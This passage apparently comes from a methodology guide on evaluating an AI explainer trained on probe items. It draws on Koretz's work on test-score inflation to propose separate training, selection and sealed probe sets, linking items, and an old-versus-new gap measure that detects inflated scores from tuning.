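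Transfer items should therefore be part of the reward, as long as the explainer is evaluated on other items. New items of the same kinds can show whether the explainer merely adapted to particular texts. To support a claim about transfer beyond the training, the final test also needs at least one kind of change that the developer never used. For example, the developer could train on refund requests and keep expense claims for the final test.

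The economist Derek Neal proposed a comparable division for schools, with one test for holding teachers accountable and another for measuring what pupils know. Koretz objects that the more alike the two tests are, the less the separation helps. The same is true of probe sets, so the final test should include something other than refund requests.

### Separate sets, few questions and planned replacement

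A developer who follows this approach needs three sets of probe items.

| Set | Use | Who sees the items | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Part of the explainer's reward | The developer | Continually, as new items become available |
| Selection | Choosing between versions | A colleague, who gives the developer only scores | After a number of comparisons fixed in advance |
| Sealed | One final claim about the chosen version | Someone outside the company | After one use |

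The preregistered plan should state how many versions the developer may compare on the selection set. The colleague should log every comparison, including those that went badly, so that readers can work out how much of the winner's lead could be luck. Reporting scores to the nearest 5 points, or only whether a version beat the current best by a set margin, gives the developer less information for tailoring versions to the selection set.

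The person who holds the sealed set shouldn't run its items through a commercial language model unless the provider agrees not to keep them. After the final test, the items can be reused in the selection set, and old selection items can go into training. The next sealed set should be ready before anyone opens the current one, because otherwise there will be pressure to use the old one again.

#### Linking old and new sets

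Replacing items makes results harder to compare over time, since the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones. Testing programmes usually solve this with *linking items*, which appear in two successive tests. If pupils do equally well on the linking items in both tests but better on the new items than on the ones they replaced, the programme concludes that the new items were easier.

Koretz warns that this can build inflation into the scale. If coaching has made the linking items easier, the programme will mistake the change for improvement in the pupils. The usual check looks for individual linking items that perform differently from the others, so it misses a change that affects them all.

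To reduce this risk, Koretz and Béguin suggest trying out several blocks of audit items together in the first year, before anyone can prepare for them, and then using a different block each year. A researcher using invoices could write 120 probes at the start, give them all to two reference groups (clerks who have seen no explanations and clerks who were told the rule), and then release 40 at a time. Each set would repeat ten items from the previous one to link the two. New clerks from both reference groups should also judge these linking items each time, because their scores can't reflect any tuning of the explainer.

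#### Tracking the gap between old and new probes

A developer who keeps the first version of the explainer can detect inflation even if the old and new probes aren't matched in difficulty. The developer randomly assigns clerks to learn from the first or the latest version, then has all of them take both sets of probes unaided. The results might look like this.

| Clerks taught by | Old probes | New probes | Gap |
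|---|---|---|---|
| The first version | 71% | 68% | 3 points |
| The latest version | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

growth of the gap = 8 − 3 = 5 points

Clerks taught by the first version, which the developer wrote before using the old probes, find the new probes about 3 points harder than the old ones. The latest version seems to be 7 points better than the first on the old probes but is only 2 points better on the new ones, so the other 5 points are inflation. Under the assumptions used earlier, and if the explanations help equally on every item of a set, detecting 5 points of inflation takes about 206 people per version.

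The new probes should include both familiar kinds of item, such as refund requests, and new kinds, such as email threads, and the researcher should score the two separately. If the latest version does worse than expected on new refund requests, the developer has probably tuned it to details of the old ones, as in coaching, and needs to add more varied refund requests to the training. If it does well on those but poorly on email threads, it has probably improved on refunds while getting worse at everything else, and the developer needs to give email threads more weight in the reward.
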